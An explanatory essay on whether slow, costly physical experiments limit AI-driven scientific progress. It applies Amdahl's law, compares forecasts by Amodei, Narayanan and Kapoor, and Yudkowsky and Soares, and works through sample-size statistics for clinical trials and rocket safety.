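# Physical experiments as a limit on AI progress: cost, speed and sample size in particle physics, clinical trials and rocket testing

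## Why some questions need a physical experiment

A physical experiment is a test whose result comes from matter, living things or people, not from a calculation. A physicist who wants to know whether a new particle exists collides protons and examines the debris. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks gives it to some patients and a dummy pill to others, then waits. To test an engine, rocket engineers fire it. Such experiments are often slow and expensive, and buying more compute, the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, does not speed them up.

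Those systems already do some of the reasoning in research. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (2026) that in May of that year AI solved a mathematics problem that had stumped experts for 80 years. If reasoning keeps getting faster and cheaper while experiments stay as slow as they are now, experiments will eventually take up most of the time spent on research. Forecasters disagree about how much this will limit what AI can achieve and whether it will also slow the improvement of AI itself.

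### What calculation leaves open

Mathematics mostly doesn't need experiments. Each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a reader can judge the proof from the page alone. If the mathematician writes it in a suitable formal language, a computer can check each step. Karthik Duraisamy, an engineer who works on turbulence, notes in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) that some proofs take only milliseconds to check.

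A chemist may know the position of every atom in a drug molecule and which protein it should block, and still not know whether patients who take it will live longer. That depends on how quickly the liver breaks the drug down, what else in the body it binds to, and what happens to a sick sixty-year-old who takes it every day for five years. Most of these facts aren't written down anywhere because nobody knows them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complains that biology always lacks clean data that separate one effect from the "10,000 confounding things" going on around it.

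A good enough reasoner can prove even a very hard theorem without an experiment, because the axioms already determine what follows from them. Existing data and theory about an untried drug are consistent with it working, doing nothing or causing harm. More thought about the same data may change how likely each outcome seems, but at some point it stops helping, and someone has to give the drug to a patient. Amodei thinks particle physics is in the same position, because physicists have a wide range of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

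Simulating a patient can't always replace testing a drug on a real one, because a simulation's output follows from its model. *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a narrow definition of a computer simulation as a program that explores, step by step, the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. If the model's equations leave out an enzyme that turns the drug into a poison, the simulation will show the patient recovering when a real patient would not. The entry quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who warns that the results of simulations "are not automatically reliable" and that justifying trust in them takes a lot of further work.

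Mary Morgan (2005) argues in *Experiments versus models* that a model can surprise the economist who built it, but an experiment can also *confound* her. With enough patience, she can trace a model's surprising result back to something she put in. An experiment contains a piece of the real world that she did not build, so it can produce a result that existing theory cannot explain. In one of Morgan's examples from laboratory economics, experimenters kept finding that people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which purely selfish players should betray each other. They first suspected a flaw in the set-up, but after many repetitions they accepted the behaviour as real and began trying to explain it.

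Emily Parke disputes this ranking in *Experiments, Simulations, and Epistemic Privilege* (2014). She argues that whether experiments support stronger conclusions than simulations, or surprise researchers in ways simulations cannot, depends on the context. She is surely right about some contexts. Anyone planning a satellite's orbit should trust the computed path over a tabletop experiment, because centuries of observation support the equations. But her argument does not help with the untried drug, because the equations themselves are in doubt and running them again cannot remove that doubt.

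Computers can also come to answer questions that once needed laboratory experiments. Working out the shape of a single protein used to take an entire PhD, but AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, now predicts one in seconds. Calculation could replace further experiments because biologists had already done so many. Duraisamy guesses that the data behind AlphaFold took about 100,000 PhD-years to produce.

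### Rounds, delays and samples

Researchers seldom learn what they want from a single test, so they work in rounds. In each round they design an experiment, run it and read the result. A home baker can complete a round in an afternoon by adding a little more salt to the dough, baking the loaf and tasting it.

Serial rounds must run one after another because each depends on the last result. In an eye test, the lenses the optician offers next depend on which of the last two looked sharper, so ten opticians could not finish the test any sooner than one. Parallel experiments run at the same time, so no result can shape another experiment in the batch. A gardener who plants twelve kinds of tomato in one spring knows by September which does best in her soil, while planting one kind a year would take her twelve years. But what she learns from the first kind comes too late to change how she planted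 the twelfth.

Researchers can sometimes save time by running more experiments at once. Suppose a chemist wants the lowest of 15 doses that has an effect, and knows that one of them does. She can test the middle dose, discard half the range, and repeat, which takes at most four rounds of one test each. Or she can test all 15 doses in a single round, at nearly four times the cost. Testing them together works only because she could list the doses in advance. When researchers need the result of one experiment to decide what the next should investigate, they have to run the experiments in sequence.

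A project's irreducible delay is the time it needs no matter how much money or intelligence goes into it. For twelve-year-old whisky, the delay is twelve years. Amodei argues that science has such delays because experiments take a certain time and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times to learn "things that can't be deduced logically". Multiplying the number of rounds that must run one after another by the length of each round gives a rough estimate of the delay. Five such rounds of a four-month mouse experiment take 20 months, even if a million AI systems read the results.

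Sample size is the number of observations (patients, collisions, flights) a result is based on. A commuter who tries a new route once and arrives early has a sample of one and has learned very little. After forty mornings she can say something about the route if the difference is more than a minute or two, but a smaller difference would take a larger sample to detect.

### Four reasons an experiment is slow

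Some experiments need equipment that does not exist yet. Duraisamy mentions telescopes that cost $10 billion, and factories that a company has to build just to find out whether an idea works at scale. AI can help to design them, and perhaps to organise the construction, but people or machines still have to build them.

Even after the equipment is built, an experiment is limited by the pace of the process it studies. In biology, Amodei writes, work with cell cultures and chemical reactions typically takes days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and experiments on people often take years, or decades if they study long-term outcomes. The case for an irreducible delay is strongest here, but even this delay depends on the experimental method. If biologists found a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, they would no longer have to wait for the animals.

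Experiments can also be slow because they need many observations. Amodei points out that the average new cancer drug lengthens survival by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large studies to tell its benefit from chance. A better drug saves time because a large effect shows up in a small group.

The last cause is the need for permission, which has little to do with nature. Regulators must approve a trial, ethics boards must review it, and institutions must agree on who may see which data. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Ran Blekhman describes many months spent on legal agreements that go back and forth between universities and on approvals for access to protected genomic data, and visas for foreign trainees that can add months or years. He thinks AI currently does almost nothing to shorten these delays. Governments and universities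 could in principle shorten them immediately, but some of the delay protects patients, and removing it would put them at greater risk.

All four causes often affect a single project. A company with a new vaccine may need a production line, a license to test it, several thousand volunteers, and then enough time for some of them to catch the disease.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect if the other parts take as long as before. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, made this argument against relying on many connected processors for future gains in computing. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing work went on managing data, or "housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He therefore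 estimated that computing could become at most five to seven times faster, however many processors engineers added.

His paper contains no equations. Others later put the argument into the formula now known as Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the improved part, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If the original time is 1, the unimproved part still takes 1 − p and the improved part now takes p/s, so S is 1 divided by the sum of the two.

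Suppose a research project takes ten years, with six spent thinking (reading, designing, analysing, arguing) and four spent waiting for experiments to finish. AI then speeds up the thinking but not the waiting.

| Speed of thinking | Years of thinking | Years of waiting | Total years | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
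| 100 times faster | 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.006 | 4 | 4.006 | 2.5 |

Thinking 100 times faster makes the project about 2.5 times faster. Even instant thought could not raise the speed-up above 2.5, because the four years of waiting would remain. Going from 100 to 1,000 times faster thinking saves about three weeks. Halving the waiting while thinking 100 times faster would cut the total to about two years and raise the speed-up to nearly five.

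Duraisamy applies the same formula to whole fields. He guesses that AI could handle 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, which would limit the speedup to a factor of 10. For commercial aviation, where companies must build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators, he guesses perhaps 30%, which would limit it to about 1.4. Nobody has measured these percentages, and he offers them only as a simple starting point for thinking about the problem. But the two limits are so far apart that the guesses could be quite wrong and mathematics would still have the higher one.

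The weakness of this argument is that it treats the waiting time as fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares challenge that assumption in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, most of it now spent in the shop. But they argue that a very fast thinker would also shorten the hour in the shop, which stands for the wait for experiments, by getting more out of old data or replacing one slow test with many quick, rough ones. They point out that people already do this when tests are expensive. Engineers test software constantly because failures do little harm, but they spend a long time getting a space probe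 right and fit as many experiments into it as they can. Duraisamy partly agrees, allowing that the proportions may change once AI passes some threshold.

The formula is also limited as a forecasting tool because it gives the length of one project without capping how many can run at once. If thinking took almost no time or money, a country with enough laboratories could start a hundred of these four-year projects together and get all their results at the end. But it could not start a second generation of projects built on those results until year five.

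### Why forecasters care

Compute is growing very quickly compared with anything in a laboratory. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly six times a year. At the current rate, quarterly sales would grow about fortyfold during the four years of waiting in the example above. All of that growth would go into the thinking, and a mouse pregnancy would still last about three weeks.

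Predictions of what very capable AI would do therefore depend heavily on the size of the untouched part. Amodei guesses that such AI would give the world the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, even though the average pace would be at least as high. The difference is that a decade has room for several rounds of slow experiments, one after another, while a single year may not have room for any.

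Amodei's main prediction is a tenfold acceleration, and Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what that would require if we treat a whole field as one long project. If waiting makes up 40% of the project's time and AI cannot shorten it, a century of progress still takes at least forty years. To fit the century into ten years, the waiting must take less than a tenth of the original time, either because it always did or because AI has shortened it.

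## Three views on how far experiments will hold AI back

People who accept Amdahl's law can still disagree about how much AI will shorten the wait for experiments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most of the wait to remain, partly because people have good reasons to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable enough thinker to get rid of most of it. Amodei thinks some of the wait is fixed, but that a huge amount of research can go on during it.

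### Experiments and institutions set the pace

Although Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they compare it to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over several decades. A new AI method has little effect until someone builds a useful product with it, and the product has little effect until people change the way they work. Each step has its own speed limit, and a better method doesn't remove the limits on later steps.

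They take the history of electricity from the economist Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and learned new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. They found out what worked by trying it in one industry after another. Probably no one could have calculated the answers in advance.

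Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of chess with driving bears more directly on experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. Developers of a chess program can make each batch of games as large as their computers allow, because losing a game hurts no one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limited how much bigger each round of driving could be than the one before, because a car's mistakes can kill people.

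A limit like that can add many rounds of testing. Suppose a company starts with a round of a thousand miles and has to work up to a round of a billion. If it can safely only double the distance each time, it needs 20 further rounds, compared with three if it could increase the distance a hundredfold each time. Faster programming shortens the gaps between rounds, but the company still has to drive them in order.

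Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that companies can avoid the problem by learning in parallel. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI system has to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy stop organisations from pooling what their systems have learned. Without sharing results, a thousand hospitals running the same experiment would not learn a thousand times as much as one.

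Another of their cases shows why developers can't rely on their own tests alone. Epic, a medical records software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well on Epic's data, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A sharper reviewer could have spotted that flaw by reading the tool's design, so this case supports their argument less well than the cars do.

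The argument is stronger when AI must go beyond what people already know. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy will probably require experiments on people and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor see "hard limits" on how fast AI can learn this way, because the experiments can harm the people in them. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly.

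In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher by training, argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. London has a housing crisis even though builders have known how to put up houses for centuries. Similarly, a trial of a better-designed drug still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and follow the drug's effects for months or years, so she rejects Amodei's suggestion that better drugs could shorten trials to about a year.

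She also describes a loop that Amdahl's law leaves out. AI needs data from human patients to design better drugs, and those data come from trials. The ten-year project example treated thinking and waiting as separate. If the last trial's data limit the quality of the thinking, slow trials hold back the thinking as well as lengthening the wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with AI continuing to improve. In a September 2025 follow-up for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints or reject it because of a breakthrough. By that standard, AI's recent successes in mathematics don't count against their view. They argue that AI cannot remove bottlenecks in the outside world by improving its own design. But in a footnote they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely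 if AI learns to improve itself.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting and the risks of advanced AI, debated Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She agreed that automating every last job would take a long time, because that depends on the most cautious users in fields such as medicine and law. But she asked where the first explosive effects would appear, especially harmful ones, since people who misuse AI won't wait for a regulator. Electricity took decades to change the average factory, but that is weak evidence of how quickly the fastest or most reckless users will adopt AI.

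### Better thinking replaces most experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a civilisation of brilliant reasoners would sometimes have to wait for results, but they argue that it would wait less often and for less time than people do now. To someone thinking 10,000 times faster than a human, a one-day test would seem to last about 27 years, so they would have good reason to spend that time looking for a quicker way to get the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished early, as a case of people finding quicker methods while thinking at ordinary human speed.

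They list six ways to save time on experiments. The simplest is to reread old data, because earlier observations may already contain the answer. They compare this to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Another way is to think harder to find a faster test that is just as reliable.

A reasoner can also run many quick, rough tests at once. If a good measurement has a typical error of one gram and a rough one ten grams, the average of a hundred rough measurements is as accurate as one good one, as long as the errors are independent. But if a drug is harmless to mice and poisonous to people, a hundred mouse tests will all give the same wrong answer.

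Combining several tests in one takes more thought to interpret, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider that a good bargain when thought is cheap. Weighing two stones on a balance is a simple case. Instead of weighing each stone separately, put both in the same pan for the first reading, then put them in opposite pans and measure the difference:

first reading = A + B

second reading = A − B

Half the sum of the two readings gives the weight of stone A, and half their difference gives the weight of stone B. Because both stones are on the balance each time, two weighings give the accuracy that would otherwise take four. The method relies on the weights adding up, but two drugs given to the same patient may interact, so their effects may not add up.

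Yudkowsky and Soares's boldest proposals are about instruments. An AI might order a single bacterium with the genetic instructions for making many drugs, rather than ask a laboratory to make them one by one. It might also design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so the AI could send new instructions without waiting for technicians. They pose these proposals as questions and don't say how to build either bacterium.

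The last option is to skip the test and build a device that will function under any of the ten best guesses about how the world works.

Any one of these methods may fail on a particular problem. But a forecaster who thinks an experiment will always take five years must believe that all six will fail, along with any others that a better thinker might find. That is a lot to believe about every experiment in science, which is much of why the argument is persuasive.

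### How typical is general relativity?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In May 1919, British astronomers led by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars close to the eclipsed sun and measured how far its gravity had bent their light. The result matched Einstein's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new data, and that this delay held up no real scientific progress because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right.

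Yudkowsky and Soares cite the orbit of Mercury as evidence. The point where the planet passes closest to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and over a century it shifts about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's equations accounted for the difference. They say scientists gave him little credit for this because astronomers had collected the data before he proposed the theory. They see the rule of counting only new observations as a crutch for a civilisation whose scientists fool themselves with hindsight and sometimes cheat.

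They are right that Mercury's orbit was strong evidence, because Einstein's equations had no constant he could adjust to get 43 arcseconds per century. A theory with several such constants could have fitted the same orbit without being true.

The eight-year figure is more of a problem. Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, only three and a half years before the eclipse. The gap is eight years only if it is counted from 1911, when he published an earlier calculation of how far the sun should bend starlight. That calculation gave about half the correct value. A German expedition went to Crimea to photograph the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out before it could. Had it succeeded, it would probably have shown that his prediction was wrong.

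Einstein corrected the number by reasoning, without eclipse data, which favours Yudkowsky and Soares's view. But for more than four of their eight years, the best available reasoning about starlight gave the wrong answer.

Reasoning from old data about Mercury's orbit also led to a mistake. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was irregular too. He again suggested that unseen matter was the cause, and came to believe it was a planet. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier was a very good reasoner with good data and a method that had already worked, but astronomers still needed telescopes to find out that he was right about Neptune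 and wrong about Vulcan.

General relativity is an unusually favourable case in other ways. The solar system has few large bodies and almost no friction, and astronomers had already been recording Mercury's movements for centuries, so Einstein didn't have to wait for those observations. A biologist with a new drug may have no comparable record, and the patient's body has far more interacting parts.

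The wait for the eclipse also did little harm because hardly anyone needed the answer to take the next step. Nobody in 1916 was building a machine that depended on general relativity. A drug company, by contrast, needs to know whether a dose is safe before it can sensibly choose the dose for its next trial.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a faster civilisation could have tested general relativity sooner, either by building telescopes to look for the effects of black holes or by comparing clocks on satellites. They say the clock comparison would take less than a day but requires spaceflight. Engineers first put a satellite into orbit in 1957, so most of the time needed for this test would have gone into building the equipment.

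Their example of skipping a test also comes from satellites. Engineers built the GPS satellites to work whether or not the clocks on board followed Einstein's theory. This took little extra work because there was only one question, with two possible answers. Three such questions have eight combinations of answers, which a designer who can allow for ten could cover, but four have 16 and twenty have more than a million. The method therefore works best when the designer has very few questions left to answer.

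The example is good evidence that some experiments are unnecessary, but weak evidence that most are. Faster thinking could increase the need for new observations, because an AI that can produce a million theories overnight will find many more that happen to fit the old data.

### A fixed delay with room for parallel work

Amodei rejects both the prediction that very capable AI will solve every scientific problem within days and the prediction that it will add very little because data and social factors limit progress. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The AI has no body, but it can direct laboratory robots or tell human staff which experiments to run.

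To estimate what such a country could achieve, Amodei borrows a question from economics. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He similarly asks how much a task would benefit from more intelligence, and lists five things that could run short once intelligence was plentiful.

The first two limits are the speed of the outside world, as in his example of slow animal experiments, and the supply of data, as in his example of physicists short of accelerator results. The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, predicting ten days further ahead takes a starting measurement about a thousand times more precise, so a far more intelligent forecaster would predict only slightly further ahead.

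The fourth limit is human constraints, such as laws and habits. Amodei blames regulation or misplaced fear for reducing the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth is physical law, which he treats as absolute. He expects AI to spend much of its time waiting at first, but he thinks the other limits will loosen over time as AI develops new experimental methods, helps to build better instruments or finds ways to improve the clinical trial system.

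Amodei's forecast that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years depends on speeding up major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks they could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

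One reason he gives is that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many of the discoveries also come from small projects that nobody thought promising, so large budgets can't be the main cause. And some arrive years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

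The CRISPR story is less clear than that. Researchers in Japan reported the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987 but didn't know what they were for. An experiment published in 2007 showed that they help bacteria resist viruses. For most of those 25 years, biologists lacked a laboratory result as well as an idea. Smarter researchers would still have needed to run that experiment, though they might have done so much sooner, which would still support Amodei.

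Amodei argues that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time. For this reason, he doesn't rule out 1,000 years of progress in a decade. He thinks a century of progress in one year is much less likely because a great many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments, new microscopes and expensive laboratories.

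Amodei's forecast of a thousand years of progress in biology is harder to defend than his main forecast of a hundred, because a thousand years presumably contains longer chains of discoveries that depend on one another. Parallel teams help only if the longest chain is short. CRISPR editing came from quite a long one. Biologists had to work out the structure of DNA before they could learn to read its sequence, and they had to read sequences before they could notice the repeats. If each step takes at least a year of experiments, however clever the researchers are, a chain of eight steps could fit into a decade, but a chain of 15 could not, even with unlimited laboratories.

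Some readers think even Amodei's extravagant forecast is too cautious. In a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that he seems to imagine AI remaining only a bit smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, and could find no argument for why it would stop there. Another person pointed to a footnote in which Amodei says AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but that limits other than intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine. That person was also unconvinced, and asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way around those limits when AI would put far more thought into them than humanity has put into any subject. A further comment suggested that human-like robots alone could speed up real-world experiments at least tenfold.

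These objections weaken Amodei's tenfold figure more than his claim of a fixed delay. He explains why a project must take some minimum time, but not why that minimum should allow ten times the present pace rather than thirty. A more intelligent system would still have to wait for experiments on each batch of mice to finish, though it might need fewer batches.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion read the forecast differently, as a prediction about what people will accept, and argued that humanity probably doesn't want everything to change that fast, even if it could. The employee still gave perhaps a 30 to 40% chance that the world would see things like advanced nanotechnology and swarms of solar collectors around the sun within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Amodei does say that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence.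 If the employee's reading is right, Amodei is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than he seems from his numbers, because people's consent partly sets the speed.

AI could also achieve something before anyone can confirm it. Amodei thinks AI might help to double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but he admits in a footnote that it may be hard to know this by then, because people would have to live long enough to show it.

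### Where the views part

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people habitually collect more observations than a good reasoner would need. Amodei partly agrees. He expects AI to design better experiments and to learn more from the first round, so that the second can focus on the key questions. But as he points out, weak drugs need large trials, so the number of patients needed will depend largely on whether AI finds treatments with large effects or keeps producing ones that help a little.

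The views differ on how much time buying more laboratories would save. Amodei's forecast depends on many independent projects, each with only a few rounds of experiments that must be done one after another. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about driving, safety can force even rich companies to work through a long series of gradually larger rounds.

Simulation might remove the need for some of those rounds. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or even computer simulations, will predict more accurately what a drug does in people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the most consequential tasks are often hard to simulate. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram describes another obstacle, which he calls computational irreducibility. Even when scientists know every rule that a system follows, they may have no way to find out what it will do except by working through it step by step,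 so a perfect model of a cell would be little help if it ran more slowly than the cell.

The views also conflict over whether the physical world slows the training of AI itself. An AI system can practise chess or programming on a computer and get results quickly, but it can't practise running a hospital that way. When Cotra asked what would follow if skills from games, code and simulations carried over to messier tasks, Narayanan replied that significant progress of this kind, or a truly convincing simulation, would be evidence against his speed limit. He also wanted to separate tasks where data are hard to collect from tasks where mistakes do serious harm, since an AI system may write good reports and still be too unreliable to spend someone's money. Cotra worries that AI companies could do nearly all of the training internally, so the outside world would see few effects until the systems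 were already very capable. Amodei says in a footnote that the physical world limits how fast AI can learn, but he doesn't say by how much.

Finally, they disagree about how far one slow step holds back everything else. Teslo thinks the loop between drug design and clinical trials can go no faster than the trials. Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast thinker would direct its effort at the slow step, so it shouldn't stay slow for long. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that effort to achieve less, because they think a product that gets past one obstacle soon meets another. A new drug that passes its trial still needs a factory, a price someone will pay, and doctors willing to prescribe it.

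## How many observations an answer needs

Yudkowsky and Soares think a good enough reasoner could learn the same things from far fewer observations than people collect today. Whether that is true of clinical trials depends on why trials need thousands of patients. Patients' outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the drug. Some would have recovered anyway, and others would have got worse whatever they took. Averaging over many patients cancels out these differences, but only slowly as the number of patients grows.

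### The square-root law

Suppose each reading of a patient's blood pressure is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. When a nurse adds two readings, the errors cancel half the time and make the total wrong by 20 the other half. The squared error of the total is therefore 0 or 400, which averages 200, twice the square of a single error. Each further reading adds 100 to the average squared error, which reaches 400 after four readings. The total is then typically wrong by the square root of 400, or 20, so the nurse's average, which is the total divided by four, is typically wrong by 5.

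Four readings have halved the error. The general rule is:

typical error of the average = σ / √n

Here σ (sigma) is the typical error of one observation and n is the sample size. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many observations. The nurse's error falls from 10 points with one reading to 1 point with 100 readings, and to 0.7 with 200.

A nurse can reduce σ with a better instrument. But taking more readings can't remove an error they all share, such as the 5 points added by a blood pressure cuff that is too tight.

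### Counting events

Trial designers choose a significance level and a power before they start. The significance level is the chance that a trial of a useless drug will appear to show an effect. At a two-sided level of 5%, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking helpful and the same chance of looking harmful. Power is the chance that the trial will detect the effect the designers are looking for if the drug has it. With 90% power, the trial has a 10% chance of missing that effect.

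Many trials count events, such as heart attacks or deaths. To plan them, statisticians often use Schoenfeld's formula, which Orué, Dinart and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, list among the standard approximations. When half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, it is:

d = 4(zα + zβ)² / (ln HR)²

- d is the number of events needed in the two groups together.
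- HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones. A drug that cuts the risk by 20% has a hazard ratio of 0.8.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which places halving a risk and doubling it at equal distances from no effect.
- zα is set by the significance level. It is 1.96 for two-sided 5%, because chance alone pushes an estimate more than 1.96 typical errors from zero one time in twenty.
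- zβ is set by the power. It is 1.28 for 90%, because an estimate falls short of the true effect by more than 1.28 typical errors one time in ten.

The formula is the square-root law rearranged. If the events divide about equally between the groups, the typical error in ln HR is about 2/√d. The true effect has to lie 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 typical errors from zero to have a 90% chance of being detected. Setting the size of ln HR equal to 3.24 × 2/√d and solving for d gives the formula.

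| True cut in risk | Hazard ratio | Events needed (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 3,790 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 844 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 508 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 88 |

The DAPA-HF trial tested the drug dapagliflozin in 4,744 people with heart failure. According to *Estimated Population Prevalence of Heart Failure with Reduced Ejection Fraction in Spain*, 386 patients on the drug and 502 on placebo died of cardiovascular causes or had their heart failure worsen. The estimated hazard ratio was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.85. These 888 events were enough for doctors to be confident that the drug worked, but even with that many, the true reduction in risk could plausibly have been anything from 15% to 35%.

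The formula uses the number of events because patients who stay well add little information. *Early and late recurrent cardiovascular events among high‐risk patients* calculates the power of a trial with 10,000 heart patients and a drug that cuts risk by 20%. The power is 57% if the trial counts events over 90 days. Over 360 days, the same patients have about twice as many events and the power rises to 86%.

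A trial may also need more events because its designers don't know whether a drug's effect will change over time. The formula assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant, but some drugs take months to work and others wear off. *An approach to trial design and analysis* examines a test that works better when the effect changes, but needs about 20% more events if the effect turns out to be constant.

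### Proving that something almost never fails

Establishing safety can take even more observations, because harmful events may never occur during the test. A rocket that fails once in every 100 flights on average has a 37% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure, so 100 flawless flights are weak evidence that a rocket is any safer than that. For a rocket with that failure rate, the chance of 300 flawless flights is only about 5%.

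Statisticians generalise this as the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

NASA's contracts with Boeing and SpaceX required the risk of killing or permanently disabling a crew member to be no higher than 1 in 270 per mission. Showing this by flying would take about 810 missions without a death or permanent disability, and one such case would raise the total to about 1,280. The space shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years.

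NASA therefore had to calculate the risk. *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that NASA had no consistent method for doing so and that its officials could get different results. GAO later recorded that NASA judged Boeing to have met the requirement in August 2019. Boeing's capsule first flew in space that December, and its first crewed flight, in 2024, had technical problems. Those problems don't prove the calculation wrong, since a capsule can have faults without killing anyone, but NASA also couldn't afford the experiments needed to confirm it.

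The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. That could still mean up to 10,000 cases if ten million people take it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and for how long. A six-month trial can't detect damage that takes two years to appear.

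### Choosing larger effects to test

The number of events a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so the best way to shrink a trial is to test a more effective drug. A drug that halves the risk needs about a tenth as many events as one that cuts it by 20%. This is why Amodei expects AI to shorten trials by designing better drugs.

An experimenter can also look for the patients whom an existing drug helps most. The AMARANTH trial tested lanabecestat, which reduces the build-up of amyloid protein in the brain, in people with early Alzheimer's disease. Its organisers stopped it early because the drug wasn't slowing mental decline. In *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data with an AI model trained on other patients. They used brain scans and a genetic marker from before treatment to sort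 the trial's patients into slow and rapid decliners.

Among the slow decliners, those on the higher dose got worse 46% more slowly than those on placebo, on a common dementia scale. The effect size (the difference between the groups divided by the spread among patients) was 0.51, compared with 0.15 for both kinds of patient together. Vaghari and colleagues calculate that a new trial limited to slow decliners would need 82 patients per group rather than 762.

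That would be an enormous saving, but the evidence for it is thin. The trial tested two doses in two kinds of patient, and only one of the four comparisons showed a clear benefit on that scale. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing, was 0.016. Multiplying by four to allow for the four comparisons gives 0.064, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the trial's main measure of thinking and memory, the benefit in the same patients could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.37).

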